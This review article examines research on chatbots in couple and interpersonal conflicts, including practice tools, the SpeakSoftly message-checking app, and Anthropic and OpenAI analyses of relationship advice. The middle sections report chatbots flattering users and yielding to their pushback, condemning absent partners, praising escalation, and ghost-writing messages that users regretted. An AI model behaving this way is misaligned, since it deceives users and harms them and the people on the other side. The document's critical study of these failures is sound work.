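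Practice didn't work for everyone. Two of the 20 people who had used Rehearsal discussed interests only once in the test. One of them said the training had taught them new methods, but that they were "stubborn by nature" and didn't want a rude person to win. Practice may improve people's skill at settling conflicts more than their willingness to settle them.

Shaikh and colleagues might have concluded that Rehearsal made people more aggressive if they had relied on questionnaires. After the test, participants who had practised with it reported forcing their own way more, and yielding less, than the comparison group did, but their messages contained fewer threats. The researchers suspect that practice had made participants better at noticing their own hostility.

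This is an early result from a small study. The team tested participants immediately after the practice and acknowledges that it doesn't know whether the benefit lasts. In the sibling mediation trials, by contrast, researchers observed children arguing on their own up to seven months after their parents' training.

Later work has used the same idea but has not repeated the test. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) describes a randomised study of 94 novice counsellors who practised on a simulated client, with or without AI feedback. Each counsellor had one assessed conversation before the practice and one after it, which makes individual change easier to see. But counselling a client is a different skill from staying calm when a flatmate criticises you.

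The closest successor for couples is ConflictLens, but Chun and colleagues report on only one user, a woman they call Jim. Unlike chatbots that tell both people they did nothing wrong, the tool classed her conflict style as "hostile" and her partner's as "validating", based on the messages she uploaded. Jim found the analysis convincing, and the simulated arguments became less confrontational when she was more patient. The researchers had no comparison group and didn't observe how she argued with her real partner afterwards.

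Testing how people handle conflict without the tool may become easier. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) describes an experiment in which 188 people aged 18 to 25 talked to AI agents. In some conversations, a model steered the agents so that the person would show how they resolved conflicts. If this works as a measure, researchers could test couples in a similar way before they get a chatbot and again after they stop using it.

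### Catching a message before it goes out

People who have learned a communication technique may still forget it once they are angry. Chan and colleagues heard this from people who had tried to use such techniques with a partner, and designed SpeakSoftly to help in the middle of an argument.

Suppose Dana types "You're a selfish slob" and presses send. The app holds the message while a language model checks it for personal judgements, labels, commands and accusations. If it finds any, a pop-up explains the problem and suggests a revision based on Nonviolent Communication, a method developed by the psychologist Marshall Rosenberg in which people say what they observed, how they feel, what they need and what they would like the other person to do. Dana's revised message might be: "The sink has been full since Thursday. I'm worn out and need some help. Could you do the dishes tonight?"

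She can edit her message or send the original. The app has no button that swaps in the suggestion, so she has to do at least some of the editing herself. She can also ask for an analysis of the last 20 messages, which includes quotes from the chat and describes the feelings and needs behind what she and Joe have written. Joe doesn't see this advice, but he can get his own.

The team tested three modes. The Basic Reminder only warned users that a message was aggressive. The Neutral Guide added the suggestions and the analysis in a matter-of-fact tone. The Empathetic Guide gave similar advice more warmly and rewarded users with thumbs-up emojis and points on a private scoreboard when they revised an aggressive message.

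In the first phase, couples used the app to discuss real disagreements of medium intensity. They had one discussion with each mode and one with no intervention, on separate days, each lasting up to 16 minutes. After each discussion, they rated statements about it on a seven-point scale. The table gives the median scores of the 31 people in the analysis.

| What people rated | No intervention | Basic Reminder | Neutral Guide | Empathetic Guide |
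|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less aggression and better communication | 5.00 | 5.29 | 5.71 | 5.71 |
| Self-reflection and empathy | 5.17 | 5.50 | 5.83 | 6.00 |
| Improvement in the relationship | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.67 | 5.67 |

Both guides scored significantly better than no intervention on communication and on the relationship. The Basic Reminder wasn't significantly better on anything, so interrupting people to let them cool down seems to do little unless the app also suggests what to say. Some participants, though, said the pause stopped them from sending something cruel.

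On self-reflection and empathy, only the Empathetic Guide did significantly better than no intervention. Chan and colleagues conclude that a warm tone is needed to change how people think about a conflict. The evidence for this is thin, because the two guides didn't differ significantly. The Empathetic Guide also added the rewards, so the trial can't separate their effect from that of the tone.

A bigger problem is that all these scores are self-reported by people who knew which version they were using. Rehearsal's participants showed how far such reports can diverge from behaviour. SpeakSoftly stored every chat, so the team could have counted hostile messages, but the main results are participants' ratings. Some of the hostility may also have been staged, since one participant deliberately typed harsh messages to see what the app would suggest instead.

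Fourteen people then used the app in real conflicts over four weeks. That was too few for useful statistics, but their interviews suggest that the mode that works best in a calm discussion may not suit a heated argument. Most participants had voted the Empathetic Guide the most effective mode, but in real conflicts people found the Neutral Guide more practical because it took less effort to read when they were angry. Some doubted that couples would move a heated argument to a separate app. The team also let couples keep their most sensitive conflicts out of the study, so it provides little evidence about the worst ones.

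### Competing for a thumbs-up

None of SpeakSoftly's modes told couples who was right, so the trial didn't test the fear that chatbots will act as referees. The app did judge users' wording, however, and one participant said its thumbs-ups triggered "a bit of competitiveness in me" and wanted to collect more. This is a mild form of the competition for a machine's approval that critics fear. But users earned approval by being kinder to their partners, and only the user could see the score. A chatbot that says who is right rewards people for making the other person look bad. Even SpeakSoftly's points might have caused trouble on a shared scoreboard, because partners could have argued about who communicated less aggressively.

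The trial didn't test over-reliance either, because the team never measured how couples argued once they no longer had the app. The researchers left a day between sessions partly to stop the effects of one mode from carrying over to the next. That makes sense for comparing modes, but a test of whether the app changes couples' own skill would need to measure that carry-over.

Some participants said they had become more careful with their words in daily life. One said they could follow advice from social media for a couple of days before slipping back into old habits, whereas the app "keeps reminding me". The reminders may be helping this person form a lasting habit, but the old habits could also return once they delete the app.

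### Prompting partners to respond to each other

Couples may also argue better if they are used to listening to each other. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* tested a chatbot that helps with this, though the researchers deliberately kept conflict out of the conversations. They randomly assigned 36 couples to one of three versions of the chatbot, which joined each couple's group chat and asked both partners the same three personal questions, including one about a dream they had never pursued.

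The first version only asked the questions. The second also explained why it was asking and responded warmly to the answers. The third did all this and then asked the partners to respond to each other, for example by suggesting a small way to help with the dream.

Feelings of closeness rose significantly only among couples who used the third version. This suggests that a chatbot helps couples more by getting them to support each other than by supporting them itself. However, these couples chatted for a median of about 80 minutes, compared with 33 for the second version and 13 for the first. Spending an extra 45 minutes talking about their hopes might bring many couples closer without special prompts.

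The chat logs also give a hint about whether couples were learning a skill. Couples who used the third version were much more supportive when the chatbot asked them to respond to each other than when they were answering its questions. While answering the questions, they were no more supportive than couples who used the second version, even though they had already practised by the second question. Their supportiveness apparently didn't carry over even to the next part of the same conversation. However, they may have been saving their support for the prompt they knew was coming, and with 12 couples per version, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

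Participants were more optimistic. One said the experience would help the couple have deeper conversations in future "even without a chatbot". The study consisted of a single session, and the researchers didn't check whether this happened. They acknowledge that they can't claim any lasting change.

Several couples also asked the chatbot for advice, including what to do when their dreams conflicted. The researchers had designed it to return such questions to the couple. An ordinary chatbot would probably have answered them, which is more convenient but gives the couple less reason to work it out together.

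### Five weeks with an ordinary chatbot

Most people who take personal problems to AI use a general-purpose chatbot that was not designed to coach people through conflict. The Microsoft-led *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) followed 149 people for five weeks in the summer of 2024. The researchers asked 89 of them to talk to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day about social and emotional matters, such as struggles in close relationships. The other 60 used AI as they normally would.

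The researchers measured how much each group changed from start to finish. The table shows the difference between the two changes in percentage points, with the range of values that fit the data reasonably well (the 95% confidence interval). A positive number means a larger increase among those asked to use a chatbot.

| Measure | Difference in change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on AI | −0.7 | −11.7 to 10.3 |
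| Liking for other people's company | +3.2 | −0.9 to 7.2 |
| Attachment to AI | +33.0 | 2.3 to 63.7 |

People who talked to a chatbot every day became more attached to it, but not measurably more dependent on it or less interested in other people. This is mildly reassuring, although the interval for dependence includes a moderate rise. About a quarter of the participants dropped out, and those who stayed may have got on better with the chatbots than those who left.

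A study by Chandra and colleagues found no harm to people's interest in others over five weeks. Liking for other people's company rose by 5.4% in the group asked to use a chatbot and by 2.2% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers see signs in the 5.4% rise that emotional use of AI can improve relations with others, but the difference between the groups is too uncertain to show this.

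Dependence in this study also means something narrower than over-reliance. The questionnaire asked about addiction-like symptoms, such as withdrawal and loss of control. Someone could have none of these and still be unable to write an apology without ChatGPT. The researchers didn't measure how well people handled conflict during or after the five weeks.

In the researchers' closing survey, a third of the people asked to use a chatbot agreed that AI was a primary source of mental health and emotional support for them, compared with 8% of the others. Part of that gap is unsurprising, since the researchers had told the first group to use it for such things. Very few people in either group thought AI had caused problems with other people.

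One participant said that the AI's advice had made it easier to "get along, not cause conflict". Another turned to ChatGPT in tears after a very bad fight with a partner, and thought that things would have got worse without it. The researchers didn't report how any later fights between the two went. When the study ended, the same participant cried while saying goodbye to the chatbot.

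## Conversation records, interviews and reported cases from everyday use

About 15% of conversations with ChatGPT are requests for life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships or other problems between people. The figures come from an internal OpenAI document that an employee shared with *The New York Times*, which reported them on November 29, 2026. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the newspaper's story. By these figures, about 7% of all ChatGPT conversations are about problems between people.

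The closest figure for Claude is about a tenth of that. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users. About 6% of the remaining conversations asked for personal guidance, and 12% of those were about relationships, or roughly 0.7% of the filtered sample.

Part of the gap may come from definitions. Anthropic counted only people who asked what they should do in their own lives, so a question like "what did he mean by this text?" might not qualify. OpenAI hasn't published the document, so its definition of life advice is unclear. People may also use Claude more for work.

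Neither figure measures mediation, or even quarrels. Someone who asks how to talk to a crush isn't in a dispute. If Dana and Joe used ChatGPT together to argue about the oven, the conversation might look like any other request for advice. A request from Dana to make a message to Joe more polite might look like help with writing.

The Claude study also has limited evidence on over-reliance. In it, 22% of people mentioned looking for support elsewhere, such as from family, friends, professionals or websites. The true share is probably higher, because people have no particular reason to tell Claude about this. But Anthropic points out that transcripts can't show whom people would have asked if they hadn't asked Claude.

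### How Anthropic looked for undermined judgment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched a larger set of records, 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025, for conversations that could undermine people's judgment. They call a person "disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about a situation are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values.

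Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these problems. The table shows how often each kind occurred, using figures from Anthropic's own summary of the study. The examples are invented.

| Potential problem | What it might look like | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms that Joe leaves dishes in the sink to punish Dana | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
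| Handing over moral judgments | Dana keeps asking Claude whether she is a good person and accepts its answers | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Handing over decisions and actions | Dana sends Joe whatever Claude writes, then asks what to send next | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model's "moderate" counts as agreeing with a human's "mild".

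About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to undermine the user's judgment, the highest rate of any topic. The rate for software development was less than 1%. About 0.6% of relationship and lifestyle conversations showed signs that this had actually happened. Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual harm are probably too low, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

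The 8% is a share of conversations, so it is a poor guide to how many people are affected. If Dana has 20 conversations with Claude about Joe, and each has an independent 8% chance of a moderate or severe rating, there is an 81% chance that at least one will get it. If instead the same 8% of users account for all such conversations, the chance that she is one of them is 8%.

The study also wasn't designed to measure over-reliance. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering, just as someone with GPS doesn't need to navigate by the stars. By this definition, Dana could lose the ability to write an apology without Claude and not be disempowered, as long as the apologies expressed what she meant. The researchers rated reliance separately and found severe cases, such as people who said they couldn't get through the day without Claude, in about 1 in 2,500 conversations.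 But they assessed each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether anyone was becoming more or less reliant.

### Verdicts on people who aren't there

In one group of severe cases, people repeatedly asked Claude to judge their romantic partners, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges. They asked "am I wrong", "does he love me" and "is this manipulation". Claude described the partners as "toxic", "narcissistic" or "cowardly" and gave instructions such as "block them". Some users decided to end the relationship based on what it said.

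Another group of conversations comes closer to the feared case, in which a chatbot asked to judge a dispute escalates it. These conversations were about conflicts with neighbours, relatives and colleagues, and opinions about institutions and public figures. Users asked "who is right", and Claude sometimes divided the blame in percentages. It also praised confrontational tactics, calling them "devastating" or a "kill shot". Users then cited its judgments to justify increasingly aggressive actions against the other side.

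This is probably the clearest sign in the records that a chatbot's verdict can make a dispute worse. But a language model wrote these descriptions by summarising many conversations at once, and the researchers noticed that such summaries weren't always accurate. Some users may also have decided to attack before they opened Claude, and wanted encouragement. Chan and colleagues fear that two people will compete for a referee's approval, but here only one person was asking, so Claude acted more as an ally.

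People nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disagreed with them. Anthropic therefore thinks reducing sycophancy is necessary but won't be enough, because users also willingly let the chatbot judge for them.

In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, an automated grader found sycophancy in 25% of relationship conversations, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had only the user's account.

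Anthropic attributes Claude's higher rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations to users arguing with it more and to Claude giving in under pressure. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Across all topics, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But if pushback had the same effect in every topic, the expected sycophancy rate for relationships would be only about 11% (0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9%). Most of the gap must have another cause, unless pushback is much more effective in arguments about relationships. One plausible cause, which Anthropic also mentions, is that Claude hears only one side's account.

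### Messages that people regretted sending

People also had Claude write their messages to the other person. In one group of conversations, it supplied romantic messages over 50 to more than 100 exchanges, with emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". Users sent the messages with few or no changes and immediately came back for the next one. The records end with the conversation, so they don't show whether users lost the ability to write their own messages, though that seems plausible if they continued for months.

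Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270 of the 1.5 million. They describe a group of about 50 cases in which people had sent romantic interests, relatives or ex-partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some of the messages escalated conflicts, and some recipients blocked the sender.

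These cases show that a message written by a chatbot can backfire, but not how often. The researchers found them partly by searching for expressions of regret, so it isn't surprising that many senders were sorry. The group probably leaves out people whose messages were well received, as well as people who regretted a message but complained about it only to a friend.

The team also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users approved more often than average of conversations with moderate or severe potential to undermine their judgment. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own. This fits the worry that people's satisfaction with a chatbot can hide the harm it does, at least until they see the result. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs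 still rated their conversations highly, perhaps because they never learned that the beliefs were false.

In the same ratings data, potentially harmful conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or a different group of people may have started leaving feedback.

### What the companies have changed

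Anthropic used its findings on relationship advice to train later models. The researchers identified ways users pressured Claude, such as criticising its first assessment or giving it large amounts of one-sided detail, and created fictional scenarios based on them. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles for Claude's behaviour.

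To test the result, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 part of a real conversation in which an older model had been sycophantic, and presented the older model's replies as its own. This makes it harder to change course, because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationship advice, and it improved on other topics too. In one case, a user asked whether some texts were anxious and clingy. An earlier model changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

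Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training, because many other things changed between the two models. An earlier Claude model also graded the later ones.

According to Faisal, the OpenAI team responsible for ChatGPT's behaviour reviewed its relationship advice and warned that it could escalate users' emotions. The team also found that ChatGPT could start analysing without enough context and give definite answers to questions that have none, such as "Will he love me again?" The warning is close to what critics fear, and it came from people who had an interest in defending the product, but an upset user doesn't necessarily make a dispute worse.

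OpenAI told the *Times* that it was working with mental-health experts on a test of how new versions of ChatGPT respond to difficult questions about relationships, but didn't say when the test would be ready. The test would let the company check for these problems before releasing a model, though it wouldn't change ChatGPT's answers by itself.

Anthropic says its safeguards mostly check individual exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time. If Dana asks a chatbot about Joe every evening for a month, each answer could be reasonable, but the habit could still do harm.

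### Asking the chatbot together

Interviews can show how people use a chatbot's answer after they close the app. For *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) interviewed 17 people aged 20 to 25 in the United States between April and July 2026. Each participant chose two of four situations and designed a chatbot that would handle them well. One of the four was a conflict with someone like a parent, flatmate or partner.

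One participant, a 22-year-old man, had used ChatGPT as a referee. He said that when its answer supports him, he feels more confident about confronting the other person and tells them that "we can ask" the chatbot. He already knows its answer when he makes this offer, though he didn't say that the answer would settle the matter.

This use is only half-shared, though it is easy to mistake for shared use. If Dana invited Joe into a conversation where ChatGPT had already agreed with her, he would be at a disadvantage, because the chatbot would already have her account and its replies might stay consistent with what it had told her. It would be fairer to start a new conversation and let Joe describe the problem first.

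The same man said that on another occasion the chatbot told him he was in the wrong, "and I had to apologize". Consulting it apparently hardened his position in one dispute and softened it in another. His experience fits the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people an AI had criticised were more willing to apologise than people it had approved of. It also suggests that some people will accept an unfavourable verdict from a chatbot, although he may have found that easier because the other person wasn't there to gloat.

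Some participants said they had learned from chatbots. One woman had picked up a structure for disagreeing with her family and was "learning the structure by heart". Another participant put phrases he liked into his own words so that what he said was still his. He also liked the chatbot describing the problem as something for both people to look at, because the other person then felt less like a target. Learning in this way is the opposite of the script-writing in the Claude records, and it might leave people better at handling disputes, but nobody observed how the participants argued.

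Participants also wanted to need chatbots less over time. One compared this to taking the training wheels off a bicycle. Another suggested that a chatbot should stop responding when a user keeps asking the same question. Dana might find that infuriating on the fifth weekend, but she would have little choice but to talk to Joe.

Others had to work to keep the chatbot from making things worse. One woman said it picked up her tone and gave "the most extreme answer", so she had to argue with it while she was upset. Another participant didn't want it to make the other person "feel like a villain". These participants knew about the risks and tried to manage them. So did those in Tseng and Liang's study, who had developed theories about how chatbots work and ways of prompting around the chatbots' limits.

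This awareness may not be typical. Liu and Ishfaq chose people with mild to moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression, and looked for more critical views of chatbots after the first round of interviews. The description of the conflict situation also said that participants were turning to the chatbot "not to take your side", which hinted at the right answer.

### Couples who calmed down and couples who split up

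The *Times* article describes a couple in their forties who use ChatGPT as a mediator when an argument gets heated. They said it slows the conversation down. Typing and waiting for replies takes time, and this delay may help as much as the advice. Writing each other letters might also help, but people seldom do that during an argument.

A chatbot isn't always neutral, even when both people in a conflict share it. The reporter in Michigan Public's story brought in ChatGPT after accusing her boyfriend, David, of giving in to anxious thoughts. According to a blog post by the marketing firm Winsome Marketing, ChatGPT kept presenting her as the reasonable communicator and David as the problem, even after she asked it for more balance. The two stayed civil enough for her to make a story about it, but a couple on worse terms might not have.

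The harmful cases are more dramatic. A husband told Futurism that his 10-year-old son overheard him and his wife fighting and texted them, "please don't get a divorce". His wife asked ChatGPT to write the reply. The couple, who were together for nearly 15 years, are now divorcing. In an article about such marriages, quoted by Longreads, a husband says that his marriage collapsed within days as his wife became more involved with ChatGPT. After he moved out, she sent him AI-generated messages that mixed spiritual and therapeutic language, and he wondered whether she had joined a cult.

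Both accounts come from the husbands. The wives might say that their marriages were already failing and that ChatGPT helped them see it or say so. The couple in the second case are fighting over custody, which gives the husband a reason to make his wife's behaviour sound strange. Conversation records are also one-sided, but they contain the chatbot user's account and usually nothing from the other person. They also rarely show the outcome. If Dana stops asking about Joe, they may have made up, or she may have moved out or switched to another chatbot.

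Published cases can't show how often chatbots help or harm people in conflicts, because some stories are much more likely to reach a reporter. Suppose 100,000 couples use a chatbot in a quarrel, and it seriously harms 1% of them and helps 20%. If one in 100 harmed couples ends up in the news, compared with one in 10,000 helped couples, readers will see ten stories about harm and two about help. Chatbots would appear to harm more couples than they help, even though they had helped 20 times as many as they harmed.

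Couples therapists have one advantage as observers, since they often hear from both partners. *Turning to ChatGPT for relationship advice could push couples further apart* (2026), which relays a report in *The Independent*, quotes therapists who worry about clients treating chatbots as neutral judges. One of them, Elinor Harvey, had seen a sharp increase over six months in clients who mentioned AI when discussing their relationships. Therapists also warned that someone who quotes a chatbot against a partner creates a two-against-one argument. But couples who settle disputes happily with ChatGPT have less reason to book an appointment, so therapists will mostly see the failures.

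These reports show that chatbots can calm a quarrel and can be involved in the breakdown of a marriage. To learn how often each happens, researchers would need to follow couples who weren't chosen for their stories, and interview both partners.

### When a neutral answer takes a side

Neutrality, which most advice about chatbots in conflicts recommends, can be dangerous when one person controls the other. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) concerns coercive control, in which one partner keeps monitoring the other, cuts them off from other people and imposes rules, until they have little freedom left. The paper cites World Health Organization figures showing that about one in four women who have ever had a partner have experienced violence from one, and describes coercive control as a central form of this violence.

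In one example from the paper, a woman's partner wants to see her location at all times. She has given up arguing and asks an AI to draft the letter he expects, in which she apologises for refusing, admits fault and promises to keep her location on.

An ordinary coach would help her make the letter warm and sincere. A mediator might treat the demand as a clash between her need for privacy and his need for reassurance, and suggest that she share her location only on weekdays. Both responses would help him control her. Even advice to consider her own part in the problem, which is good for Dana and Joe, could harm her, because women in such relationships often already blame themselves for resisting.

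The partner could also use the chatbot himself. If he asked whether it was reasonable for couples to share their locations, a balanced answer would mention that many do so happily. He could then show her ChatGPT's answer as evidence that there is nothing wrong with location sharing.

Abuse can be hard to recognise because people may mention it a little at a time. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes a test that spreads five signs of domestic abuse across more than 20 messages and varies how obvious they are. In the mildest version, a woman writes that her boyfriend "likes to keep an eye on what i spend", which could be true in many harmless relationships. In the most obvious version, she can't really spend anything without his approval, has stopped seeing friends and is scared of setting him off. A chatbot that assessed each message separately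 could easily miss the milder pattern.

*Same violence, different answer* cites an earlier expert review of four models' answers to questions about abuse through technology. The review found that 60% of the answers lacked critical safety warnings, although two of the models had been built specifically for people facing violence from a partner.

A chatbot can also make the opposite mistake and call an ordinary partner abusive because one person is angry. Sharma and colleagues counted such labels, and instructions like "you must leave", as signs that Claude might be replacing the user's judgment with its own. But some of those partners may have been abusive, and telling the user to leave could then have been good advice. The model that rated the conversations had only the user's account, so it often couldn't have known whether the partner was abusive. Sharma and colleagues do say that safety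 should come before autonomy for people in acute crisis.

A chatbot could ask what happens when the user says no, so it may not need to decide whether someone is an abuser. If Dana refuses to clean, Joe grumbles and the oven stays dirty. But if the woman in the example refuses to share her location and is afraid of what her partner will do, she needs help with her safety more than with her wording.

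She could answer that question honestly only in private, so one-sided use is better than shared use here. A shared chatbot would give the partner an audience and make it risky for her to contradict him. Even a private conversation isn't safe if he goes through her phone, as the boyfriend does in the most obvious version of the test. The trial of Amanda excluded people who reported violence, so it offers little guidance for this case.
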